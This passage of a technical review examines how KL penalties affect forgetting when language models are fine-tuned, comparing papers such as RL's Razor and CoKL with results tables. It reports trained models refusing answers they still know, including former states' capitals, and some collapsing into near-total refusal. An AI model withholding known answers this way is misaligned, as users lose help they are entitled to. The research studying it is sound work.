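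They prove that an ordinary penalty permanently keeps accuracy below 1. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the best accuracy under a reverse KL penalty is σ( logit(b) + 1/β ), where logit(b) is ln[ b/(1 − b) ]. In the example about Australia's capital, b is 0.6 and β about 0.56, so accuracy stops at 0.90. The shortfall depends heavily on β. At β = 0.001, the value they chose for reverse KL in their language-model experiments, the best accuracy is indistinguishable from 1, even if the reference model answers correctly only once in a million attempts. The theorem therefore can't explain why reverse KL did badly in those experiments.

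The experiments used three Qwen3 models, trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. During the chat stage, the KL term applied only to maths problems, drawn from a store of up to 512, and not to the chat prompts. This is closer to replaying old material than to the usual RLHF penalty. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests, which measures retention, and average reward on chat, which measures performance on the new task and has no fixed scale.

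| Training on chat | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No KL term | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Replay of correct answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
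| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Without a KL term, the smallest model lost almost all its measured ability in mathematics. CoKL kept most of it and still matched the chat score of the unpenalised model. But its advantage over ordinary forward KL is mainly in chat. For the two larger models, the maths scores of forward KL, replay and CoKL are within half a point of one another. All three methods train on the reference model's own answers to old problems, which probably explains most of the retained maths ability.

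An ablation on the 1.7B model supports this reading. On a scale where the maths score before chat training is 100 and the score without a KL term is 0, CoKL reached 75. Removing the part of the loss that pulls the model towards the stored correct answers lowered this to 4. Using more old problems in each update improved retention.

Surprisingly, the 4B model trained with a reverse KL penalty kept far less mathematics than the unpenalised one and also did worse at chat. The researchers had tuned β only on the 1.7B model. Of the values they tried there, forward KL worked best at β = 1 and reverse KL at β = 0.001, the smallest value tested for reverse KL. The 4B result may be due to that setting rather than to reverse KL in general, but it shows that adding a KL term can make forgetting worse.

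Mathematics is also a doubtful proxy for factual recall. A maths problem often has many correct solutions, and CoKL preserves the balance among them, but a trivia question may have only one correct answer with one wording. Then q⁺ and p⁺ both put all their probability on the same string, so the CoKL penalty is zero whether the model gives that answer 60% of the time or 1%.

The practical version of CoKL samples eight new answers to each old question. As a partial safeguard, if all eight are wrong, the loss simply raises the probability of the stored correct answers. For the single-answer question, all eight would be wrong in 0.07% of batches while the model was still right 60% of the time, in 43% once it was right 10% of the time, and in 92% once it was right 1% of the time. CoKL would therefore do almost nothing for such a fact until the model had mostly stopped producing it.

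## Experiments that plot forgetting against measured divergence

Runs with the same β can end at very different divergences, so a sweep of β is weak evidence about the effect of divergence itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, instead plotted forgetting against the KL that each run reached. They concluded that forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much the model forgets outside that task, whatever the training method, and called this an "empirical forgetting law". If it holds generally, developers could estimate forgetting during training without testing any old abilities. Two other papers found a weaker relation in language models, and none of the three papers plots KL against factual recall alone.

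### The evidence for a forgetting law

In the main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues took Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions, and trained it further on maths, chemistry or the use of software tools. Some runs used SFT, and the demonstrations for maths and chemistry were correct answers from larger models. Other runs used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 here) and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty.

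The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), IFEval (obeying exact instructions about format and length) and HumanEval (writing code). They trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes, then compared the Pareto fronts of two methods, GRPO and SFT. With GRPO, the combined score on the six benchmarks stayed nearly flat as the model got better at the new task. With SFT, the score fell, most steeply when the new task was maths. A 7-billion-parameter robot model showed a similar contrast when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

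A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language-model runs (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors around the curve average zero. But errors always average zero around a least-squares curve with a constant term, so the zero average doesn't rule out other causes.

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so the study also used a toy version of the experiment. A three-layer network first learned two tasks from 500 images each: identifying items of clothing and sorting handwritten digits into even and odd. On the digit task, any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. The study then trained the network further on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at identifying clothing.

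The toy task has many equally correct solutions at different distances from the starting network. For an image of a 4, the network begins with about 20% on each of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, because its first training labels were random digits of the right parity. In one set of SFT labels, every even digit was labeled 0. Learning these labels perfectly produces a reverse KL of ln 5 = 1.61 nats from the starting network. In a second set, even digits were labeled either 0 or 4, which gives 0.92 nats if the two are equally common. Reinforcement learning rewards any even answer, so the network can keep giving all five even digits.

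Despite these differences, one curve fit the results from all the methods, with an R² of 0.96. The table compares forward KL with other measures of change in the same toy experiment.

| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weights, each weighted by its importance to the old task | 0.58 |
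| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Internal activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Internal activations, summed absolute change | 0.52 |
| Weights, summed absolute change | 0.34 |

Forward KL predicts forgetting better than reverse KL by only 0.03, so the reverse KL that RLHF software already logs would have worked almost as well here. Weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, which is more surprising because older methods for preventing forgetting restrict those changes. Large weight changes sometimes occurred without any forgetting, and models sometimes forgot facts even though their weights had changed little.

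The table leaves out KL on the clothing images, even though it would measure change on the old task directly and would have been easy to compute in the toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that nobody can measure it for a large language model, whose old tasks are practically unlimited. That is a good reason to want a substitute, but without the comparison we can't tell how much is lost by using it.

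A correlation across runs could also arise because a higher learning rate increases both KL and forgetting. The best evidence against this explanation is an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues chose the training labels. For each image, they calculated the distribution of labels that gives perfect accuracy while staying as close as possible to the starting network. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution retained more than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's retention. In this toy setting, retention depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

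The paper defines the oracle by forward KL, which cannot be right as written. Perfect accuracy requires zero probability for every wrong digit, which makes forward KL infinite for all candidates. Minimizing reverse KL has a simple solution, the starting distribution with the wrong digits removed and the rest scaled up, and the experiment probably used this.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

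The same solution underlies the paper's theorem. As before, b is the reference model's probability of a correct answer and q⁺ its distribution over correct answers. Every model p that always answers correctly satisfies

KL( p ‖ q ) = KL( p ‖ q⁺ ) − ln b

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the nearest perfect model is q⁺, at a distance of −ln b. In the example about Australia's capital, b is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51 nats.

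Sampling answers from a model and discarding the wrong ones produces samples from q⁺. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO in effect alternate this filtering with a step that fits the model to the remaining answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process converges to the successful model with the lowest reverse KL from the starting point. SFT has no such bias toward low KL, because its demonstrations can come from any source.

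The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and models that form an exponential family, which neural networks generally don't, as the paper acknowledges. Each fitting step must also be exact, or its errors must add up to a finite total. Two other requirements can't both hold literally, because every model in the family must give every answer some probability, yet at least one must give wrong answers zero probability. The theorem can therefore describe only a limit that training approaches.

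For factual questions, it probably matters little in practice. If a question has a single acceptable answer in a single wording, only one distribution is successful, and SFT and reinforcement learning both lead to it. Any choice among solutions then concerns only the wording around the fact.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out which feature of reinforcement learning matters. One that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which also trained on wrong answers but took all its answers from outside the model, behaved like SFT. The advantage therefore seems to come from on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it trains.

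In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop on five other tests: the two remaining tasks, a set of maths problems and two safety tests. SFT on MMLU raised the 8B Llama's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tests by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on the other tests.

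They then removed GRPO's KL penalty by changing β from 0.05 to 0. Gains and drops stayed about the same, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. This is some evidence against the belief that the penalty is what protects old abilities. It also fits *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs stayed near the reference model without a penalty.

The age of the training data made a larger difference. Chen and colleagues tested a version of SFT called Self-SFT, in which they sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs (passes through the data). The models forgot heavily. When the researchers sampled new answers at the start of every epoch, the models forgot little or nothing and reached comparable or better accuracy on the new task. Developers may therefore get most of the benefit without generating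 new answers at every step.

Self-SFT is a problem for the oracle argument because it shows that training towards a nearby distribution doesn't guarantee that the model stays near. Self-SFT trains on samples from q⁺, the nearest successful distribution, and SFT on that distribution caused the least forgetting in the toy experiment. The reverse KL of q⁺ is only 0.9 nats on a question that the model gets right 40% of the time. Yet the 1B Llama, trained this way on MMLU, lost 34.6 points on the other tests and ended at a forward KL of 39.3. A likely reason is that five samples represent a distribution over long answers very poorly, so the model learned those particular texts.

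On-policy data also have limits. Chen and colleagues simulated old and new behaviour as two bell curves, similar to the mixture model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan. Reverse KL kept the old curve largely intact when the new curve started fairly close to its target, but the old curve began to degrade as that distance grew.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found a practical case in which on-policy data were not enough, using self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In SDPO, the model answers a prompt, and a copy of the model that is also given extra help, such as a worked solution, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. All the text is on-policy, but the target comes from a copy with more information.

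Their theorem shows that this target is usually farther away than it needs to be. Let t be the target, and n the nearest distribution to the reference q with the same success rate as t. Then

KL( t ‖ q ) = KL( n ‖ q ) + KL( t ‖ n )

The last term is the excess, which is positive whenever the informed copy favours one style of reasoning over others that work equally well. Wang and colleagues assume the forgetting law to get from excess KL to excess forgetting, so the theorem isn't evidence for the law.

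Their experiments measured how far the weights and responses had moved, but not the KL divergence, so they test a related idea. SDPO moved both further than GRPO. After training on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, the GRPO model scored above the starting model in every category. The SDPO model learned the first tasks faster but ended up scoring below the starting model on logic and knowledge, and one version of SDPO collapsed after the third task.

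### Weaker correlations in other experiments

Chen and colleagues also checked the forgetting law directly by estimating forward KL from 100 examples of each new task. The table gives the average drop on the other tests, in percentage points, followed by the KL.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT: drop, KL | SFT: drop, KL | GRPO: drop, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
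| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 | 0.3, 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1254.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 | 0.9, 34.9 |

The reported correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. The 18 pairs in the table give exactly this figure, so it appears to describe only the two smallest models. A few enormous values for Countdown lower the correlation. Using the logarithm of KL raises it to 0.62.

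GRPO has both the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. The two kinds of SFT fit the law badly, since the version with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six rows. Without GRPO, the correlation across the remaining 12 runs is 0.37, which could easily be chance. KL separates reinforcement learning from SFT here, but it is a poor guide to which of two SFT runs will forget more.

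Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law in a different situation, where a finished model has to learn new facts from documents. One document set, KUP, contained 5,000 invented news reports about changes in the world, and the other, BioASQ, contained biomedical texts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with several methods and correlated KL on the training text with the performance lost on IFEval and a maths benchmark.

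For the news reports, all four correlations between KL and forgetting were positive, ranging from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical texts, higher KL went with less forgetting on IFEval for both models (−0.54 for Llama and −0.55 for Qwen) and on maths for Qwen (−0.40). Only the correlation for Llama on maths was positive (0.39), consistent with the law.

Each correlation is based on six runs. With that few, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight does. A measured value of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention the small sample. Their result does not confirm the law, but it is much too imprecise to refute it.

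### Where the papers measured KL, and how well

KL on the new task can predict forgetting only if it correlates with KL on old tasks. The toy experiment had one new task and one old one, so this could hold quite reliably. It becomes doubtful with several new tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved the 1B Llama 70.6 nats from its starting point without any loss elsewhere, while the 1.5B Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU moved it only 3 nats. Answer length probably explains part of the difference, but a KL budget chosen on one task would still have been useless on the other.

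*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* points out that Pinsker's inequality requires KL on the old tasks, and argues that KL on the new task can stand in for it only if the tasks are similar enough. In its experiments, models that take images and text were trained on a series of recent tasks, including medical textbook questions, navigation and financial charts. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning forgot badly. GRPO's KL penalty, which applies to the current task, slowed learning without reducing the forgetting.

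The proposed remedy is to limit how much the weights that moved most on earlier tasks can change, as an easier-to-compute substitute for KL on those tasks. The justification is that, for small changes, this KL is approximately a weighted sum of squared weight changes. The toy experiment in *RL's Razor* gives some reason for caution, since similarly weighted changes predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.58. Perhaps the networks had moved too far for the approximation to hold.

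Wang and colleagues add that forgetting depends on the old task as well as on how far the model moved. They measured how different each test was from the training material. With SDPO, scores mostly improved on tests that were very similar or very different, and fell most on those in between. A single KL value measured on the new task is therefore not enough to predict which old abilities will suffer.

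The direction of KL probably explains little of the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used forward KL, and in the toy experiment forward and reverse KL predicted forgetting about equally well. The source of the text could matter more. Padmanabhan and colleagues computed KL per token on documents that neither model had written, while the other two papers used KL over whole answers.

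Random errors in measuring KL also push a correlation towards zero. If half the variation in the measured KL were noise, a true correlation of 0.74 would appear as 0.52. Chen and colleagues' estimates from 100 examples may well be that noisy for Countdown, so the true relationship could be stronger than the one they measured. Measuring KL more precisely on the same checkpoints would settle this with little extra work.

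### What happened to the factual benchmarks

Even a perfect correlation between divergence and the combined score in *RL's Razor* would be weak evidence about factual retention. Of its six benchmarks, only MMLU tests factual knowledge broadly. TruthfulQA, which doesn't appear in the other papers, tests resistance to popular myths, and the remaining four need few stored facts. The forgetting curves combine all six into one score, which could fall steeply without any change in the MMLU score.

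Padmanabhan and colleagues' results suggest that losses in instruction following and coding would affect such an average more than losses in knowledge. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news reports, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 14.9 points on IFEval (instruction following) and 9.2 on HumanEval (coding), but only 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test with up to ten options per question. If these were three of six benchmarks and the other scores had not changed, the average would fall by 4.8 points, and MMLU-Pro would account for only about a sixth of that drop.

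The abilities that fell most were those that the developers' own post-training had improved most, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3 8B. That post-training had greatly improved instruction following, maths and coding, but had changed scores on knowledge tests less. Facts learned in pretraining may therefore be harder to lose than the skills whose decline usually shapes a forgetting curve.

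Their paper also gives MMLU-Pro scores with and without a KL penalty, at β = 0.1. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Before | News, no penalty | News, KL penalty | Biomedical, no penalty | Biomedical, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.8 | 32.8 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.9 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.7 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 37.5 | 40.4 |

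The effect of the penalty ranges from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 4.6, with an average gain of 0.7, so it gives no consistent protection. The paper also reports scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but they lie between 25% and 31%. Guessing among the test's four options gives 25%, so these scores had almost no room to fall.

Some of the MMLU-Pro changes may have little to do with knowledge. Qwen3 8B scores 34.7 with its reasoning mode off and 11.3 with it on. The weights are the same, and the difference is larger than any change in the table. Chen and colleagues' 8B Llama gained 14.6 points on held-out MMLU questions after GRPO training, although the reward depended only on whether its answers to other questions were right. It probably became better at using facts it already had.

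Wang and colleagues report results separately for two knowledge-related tests, MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and GPQA. Their model scored far above guessing on GPQA. The table averages four separate runs for each method, on maths, science, tool use and coding.

| Training | MMLU-Redux (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 62.9 |
| GRPO | 85.9 | 62.6 |
| SDPO, frozen copy as teacher | 86.7 | 60.3 |
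| SDPO, teacher updated by 5% per step | 85.4 | 57.2 |

The frozen-teacher version of SDPO changed the model more than GRPO did, but its average score was slightly higher on MMLU-Redux and lower on GPQA. GPQA requires difficult reasoning as well as knowledge, so the contrast would make sense if larger changes mainly damaged reasoning and left most facts available. The contrast could also reflect the particular training tasks, since each was run only once and the results have no margin of error.

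In one comparison that did not use benchmarks, Shenfeld and colleagues gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to models before and after training and measured whether paragraphs with similar internal representations stayed similar. On a scale where 1 means the similarities did not change, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, at about the same accuracy on the new task. This suggests that SFT changed more than the format of the answers. But a model can rearrange its representations and still recall the same facts, so closed-book questions would also have been useful.

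All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT runs on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, but did not relate it to KL. The largest model in the KL correlations above is Llama 3.1 8B, with six runs per correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know how the law behaves at the scale of leading models.

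## Closed-book question answering under a KL penalty

The experiments that measured divergence barely tested factual recall. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested recall in detail but did not report the divergence. They trained models under a KL penalty to answer trivia questions from memory, then compared each answer with the one the model gave before training. On new questions, few correct answers became wrong. Far more became "I don't know", although the models had retained most of the facts in question.

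### Teaching a model when to answer

Yue and Vance trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 814 runs. A standard run trained the model on 750 questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open and tested it on about 750 others from the same dataset. The model had to give a short answer or reply "I don't know". A grader gave a reward of 1 for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time.

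The runs differed mainly in the grader. Some used an answer key, and others used a judge model that was given the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model than the two in training, and several judge models with 8 to 13 billion parameters graded from only the question and the proposed answer.

Training used GRPO for 120 steps, with LoRA adapters and a coefficient of 0.2 on the reverse KL from the model before this training. The penalty applied to factual questions much like those in the test, so it was more likely to protect recall than it would be in ordinary RLHF.

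A coefficient of β = 0.2 is a weaker penalty here than it would be with unscaled rewards, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group of sampled answers by their standard deviation. If a group contains only rejected answers and refusals, its rewards are 0 and 0.5. Their standard deviation is at most 0.25, so the division widens the gap between them from 0.5 to at least 2. In the exact solution of the penalised objective, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of refusing over giving a rejected answer by 12, while a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 22,000. Other papers' values of β are comparable with this one only if those papers scale rewards in the same way.

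### Few answers changed

The table shows results on new questions. The middle columns count changes per 100 questions. The last column gives forced-answer accuracy, which is accuracy when the model can't refuse. To measure it, Yue and Vance blocked the first token of any refusal the model began and let it try again, up to five times. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| Grader | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in forced-answer accuracy (points) |
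|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.15 (−1.96 to +1.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.37 (−0.48 to +1.22) |
| Judge shown the reference answer | 1.9 | 1.1 | +0.28 (−1.66 to +2.23) |
| Model's own majority vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.87 (−1.71 to −0.03) |

In the majority-vote runs, the grader accepted the answer given by most of the untrained model's 32 samples, so the reward contained no new information about what is true. These runs also turned 1.1 right answers per 100 questions into wrong ones. Most of the losses in the other runs are therefore probably a side effect of training, regardless of what information the reward contains.

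Most of the answers that changed were ones on which the untrained model's 32 samples had agreed less. With the answer key, Sonnet, or the judge shown the reference, only 1% of right answers became wrong when at least 20 samples had agreed on them, compared with 7% to 12% of right answers with less agreement. This is expected with greedy decoding, because a small shift in probabilities can change the output when the top candidates are close.

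Forced-answer accuracy stayed within half a point of the untrained model's for the three graders that had the correct answers. There was also no sign that refusals hid a loss. When models trained with the answer key were forced to answer questions they had refused, they were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the untrained models. The intervals rule out a large average loss but allow a net loss of up to 2 points.

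The tested facts may have been unusually robust, because the PopQA questions were about the best-known people, places and works in that dataset, and obscure facts could be easier to lose. Model size also seems to matter. In the two main models, 94.5% of the correct answers after training matched the answers before it. In two smaller models, Phi-4-mini and SmolLM3, the figures on TriviaQA were 86% and 82%.

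The penalty did not stop the models from learning false answers to the training questions. When a lenient judge accepted many errors on PopQA, wrong answers that it had rewarded replaced the original answers to 19% of the training questions for Qwen and 10% for Llama. Some of the original answers were also wrong, so not every replacement removed a correct one.

The learned errors hardly spread to other questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers on training questions, but 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

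### Training without the penalty

Yue and Vance also ran 29 experiments in which they varied the KL coefficient or the length of training. They summarise these without giving results for each coefficient, so readers can only compare runs with a penalty to runs without one.

| | With the KL penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to new questions that differ from the untrained model's | 8–17% | 22–94% |
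| Measured KL divergence | Not reported | Not reported |

The penalty clearly kept the answers closer to the originals. It is unknown whether a coefficient of 0.05 would have worked as well as 0.2, and retention can't be plotted against KL divergence for these runs because the divergence wasn't measured. The released data include every run's answers, so other researchers could at least calculate retention for each coefficient.

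A model's answer can change without a fact being lost, because the model may replace one wrong answer with another or reword a right one. Accuracy is more informative, and Yue and Vance report it on TriviaQA for eight runs without a KL penalty. The figures are changes in percentage points from the untrained model.

| Reward, with no KL penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | −36.3 | +1.4 |
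| Answer key that also accepts 35% of wrong answers | −2.8 | +2.0 |

Without a KL penalty, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 38.6% in the two Llama runs with the lenient judge. With the penalty and the same judge, Llama scored 78.8 before training and 78.4 after, on a slightly more generous measure that gives half credit for declining to answer. This is the most direct evidence so far that a KL penalty can preserve accuracy on factual questions. But the benefit depended on both the model and the reward, since the other three combinations changed little without a penalty.

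Even Llama's large fall may not reflect lost knowledge. The lenient judge accepted many wrong answers, and without a KL penalty, training can move a model toward any answer the judge accepts. In one extreme run without the penalty, a smaller Granite model ended up giving the same invented sentence in answer to 590 of 718 questions, because its judge accepted that sentence. Blocking refusals can't uncover hidden facts in such runs, since the eight models in the table declined fewer than 2% of questions. Yue and Vance say the two Llama models lost answers, but they did not test whether repeated sampling or brief retraining would recover them.

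### Withheld capitals

A judge that doesn't see the reference answer has to be strict to teach abstention. In the strictest setting, Yue and Vance let each judge accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judge based on Qwen3.5 9B then accepted an answer only if it estimated the probability of correctness to be above about 0.98. After Llama was trained on PopQA with this judge, it declined 61% of new questions, and its accuracy fell from about 80% to 38%.

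When Yue and Vance blocked refusals, the models trained with this judge scored on average only 1.8 points below the untrained ones across the three datasets. On an ordinary closed-book test, which allows refusals, the trained models would appear to show catastrophic forgetting.

The refusals were concentrated on certain subjects. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire. None of these questions was in the training data. After training, it refused 98% of the 187 questions, though it still answered nearly every question about the capitals of 65 present-day countries. When "I don't know" was blocked, it gave a correct capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. Retention would be 2% if measured by plain accuracy, compared with about 94% when answers are forced.

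Some of the remaining 6% were correct capitals spelled in ways the answer list didn't include. Others may be real changes. For the Ottoman Empire, four of the six trained models answered Edirne, an earlier capital, instead of Constantinople.

A few training examples caused the refusals. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance built a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on these 12 answers. The trained models refused to give 5% of the former-state capitals they had known when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

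KL divergence is a poor measure of retention in this situation. If s is the trained model's probability of refusing a question, the split used earlier for right and wrong answers becomes

KL( p ‖ q ) = KL( refuse/answer ) + s · KL( refusals ) + (1 − s) · KL( answers )

The first term compares only how often the two models refuse. If the probability of refusing rises from 1% to 98%, this term is 4.4 nats, even if every fact is intact. If the distribution of non-refusal answers also changes drastically, with a divergence of 5 nats, the total rises by only 0.1 nats. Reverse KL therefore increases sharply when the model starts refusing, but barely changes if the model also loses the facts behind those refusals.

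In the runs with the strict Qwen judge, the small loss in accuracy does seem to come from the questions the models refused. When forced to answer those questions, they were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the untrained models. Since they refused 59% of all questions, this difference accounts for nearly the entire 1.8-point loss. But the models trained with the answer key lost no accuracy on the questions they refused, so weak protection of the answers hidden by refusals does not always lead to forgetting.

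### Models that refused everything

In 31 of the 814 runs, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to at least 95% of new questions. Yue and Vance exclude these collapsed runs from their comparisons between graders, including the forced-answer figures above. When they blocked refusals in five of the collapsed runs, the model still did not recover most of the facts.

Four of the five collapsed runs were Qwen models trained with the answer key on NQ-open. The key checks for a match with short reference answers, and on this dataset it rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, which increased the incentive to refuse. When forced to answer, the four models were right on 4.4% of questions, compared with 26.0% for the untrained model. Including the collapsed runs widens the average drop in forced-answer accuracy with the answer key from 0.15 to 2.2 points relative to the untrained models. The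 collapsed runs had the same KL coefficient of 0.2 as the others, so the penalty did not guarantee retention.

Part of the measured loss may come from the test itself, since 45% of the forced attempts ended without an answer. About 8% of the attempts that produced an answer were correct, which is still less than a third of the untrained model's score. Yue and Vance conclude that a collapsed model has lost answers as well as the tendency to give them. Brief retraining, or a prompt with example answers, might recover more answers.

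The split of reverse KL suggests an untested explanation for why these models fared so much worse than those that refused only some questions. When all eight samples are refusals, their rewards are equal, so the reward no longer trains the model. The penalty also covers almost no answers, because it applies only to text the model samples. A model that still answers two questions in five gets regular corrections to its answers, and these may help preserve the facts it withholds when it refuses.

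### The same β with different losses and learning rates

Yamamoto and Kawahara first taught Llama 3 8B Instruct new facts by training it on synthetic text about 265 articles and stories. This raised its closed-book accuracy on QuALITY, a four-option multiple-choice test, from 41.2% to 56.2%. They then applied DPO with β = 0.1.

For each training question, the preferred answer was a reference answer and the rejected one came from the model itself. In about two thirds of the pairs, the rejected answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO therefore lowered the probability of many correct answers. The style-debiased version, SD-DPO, reverses the preference in these pairs and weights them so that the effects of style cancel out. The table shows QuALITY accuracy at the end of training, in percent.

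| Learning rate | DPO | SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| 0.00000025 | 56.3 | 57.2 |

β was the same in all six runs, yet the results range from 9 points below the starting score to nearly 2 above it. Differences of a point or two could be chance, since repeated runs of SD-DPO varied by about that much. The fall to 47.0% is far too large for that, but broken formatting contributed to it. Only 64% of that model's replies contained a usable answer, and the score covers only those.

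IPO, the loss that pulls the model towards a fixed target, finished at 46.0% with the middle learning rate, below DPO. This seems odd because, in Tang and colleagues' version, the same β kept models closer to the reference model under IPO than under DPO. However, Yamamoto and Kawahara used an implementation that averages log-probabilities over tokens. At β = 0.1, its target is a lead of 5 nats per token, which is very large for answers of 60 words or more.

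They repeated the comparison on AToKE, a set of facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. The models answered in free text, and another model graded the answers. β was again 0.1.

| Model | After learning the facts (%) | After DPO (%) | After SD-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 73.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.4 | 48.5 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.4 | 67.3 | 91.6 |

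DPO lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 36 points, while SD-DPO raised it by nearly 5 with the same facts and the same KL coefficient. Without KL measurements, we can't tell whether DPO also moved the models further than SD-DPO did. The preference data covered the same facts as the test, so the gains from SD-DPO partly reflect extra practice on those facts, not just retention.

A small net change in accuracy can also hide larger losses. On questions that gave a date and asked for the newer fact, SD-DPO lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 90.1% to 87.0%. The model gained 725 answers but lost 1,001, about one in eight of those it had known. In 72% of the losses, it gave an answer that belonged to a different case in the dataset. A change of style or a refusal can't explain these errors, because the model confused one fact with another.

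In Yamamoto and Kawahara's QuALITY experiments, final closed-book accuracy differed by up to 11 points between runs, yet every run lost between 1.4 and 1.6 points on an average of six general benchmarks, including MMLU. A stable average on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model has retained facts it has only just learned.

### Reruns of factuality training

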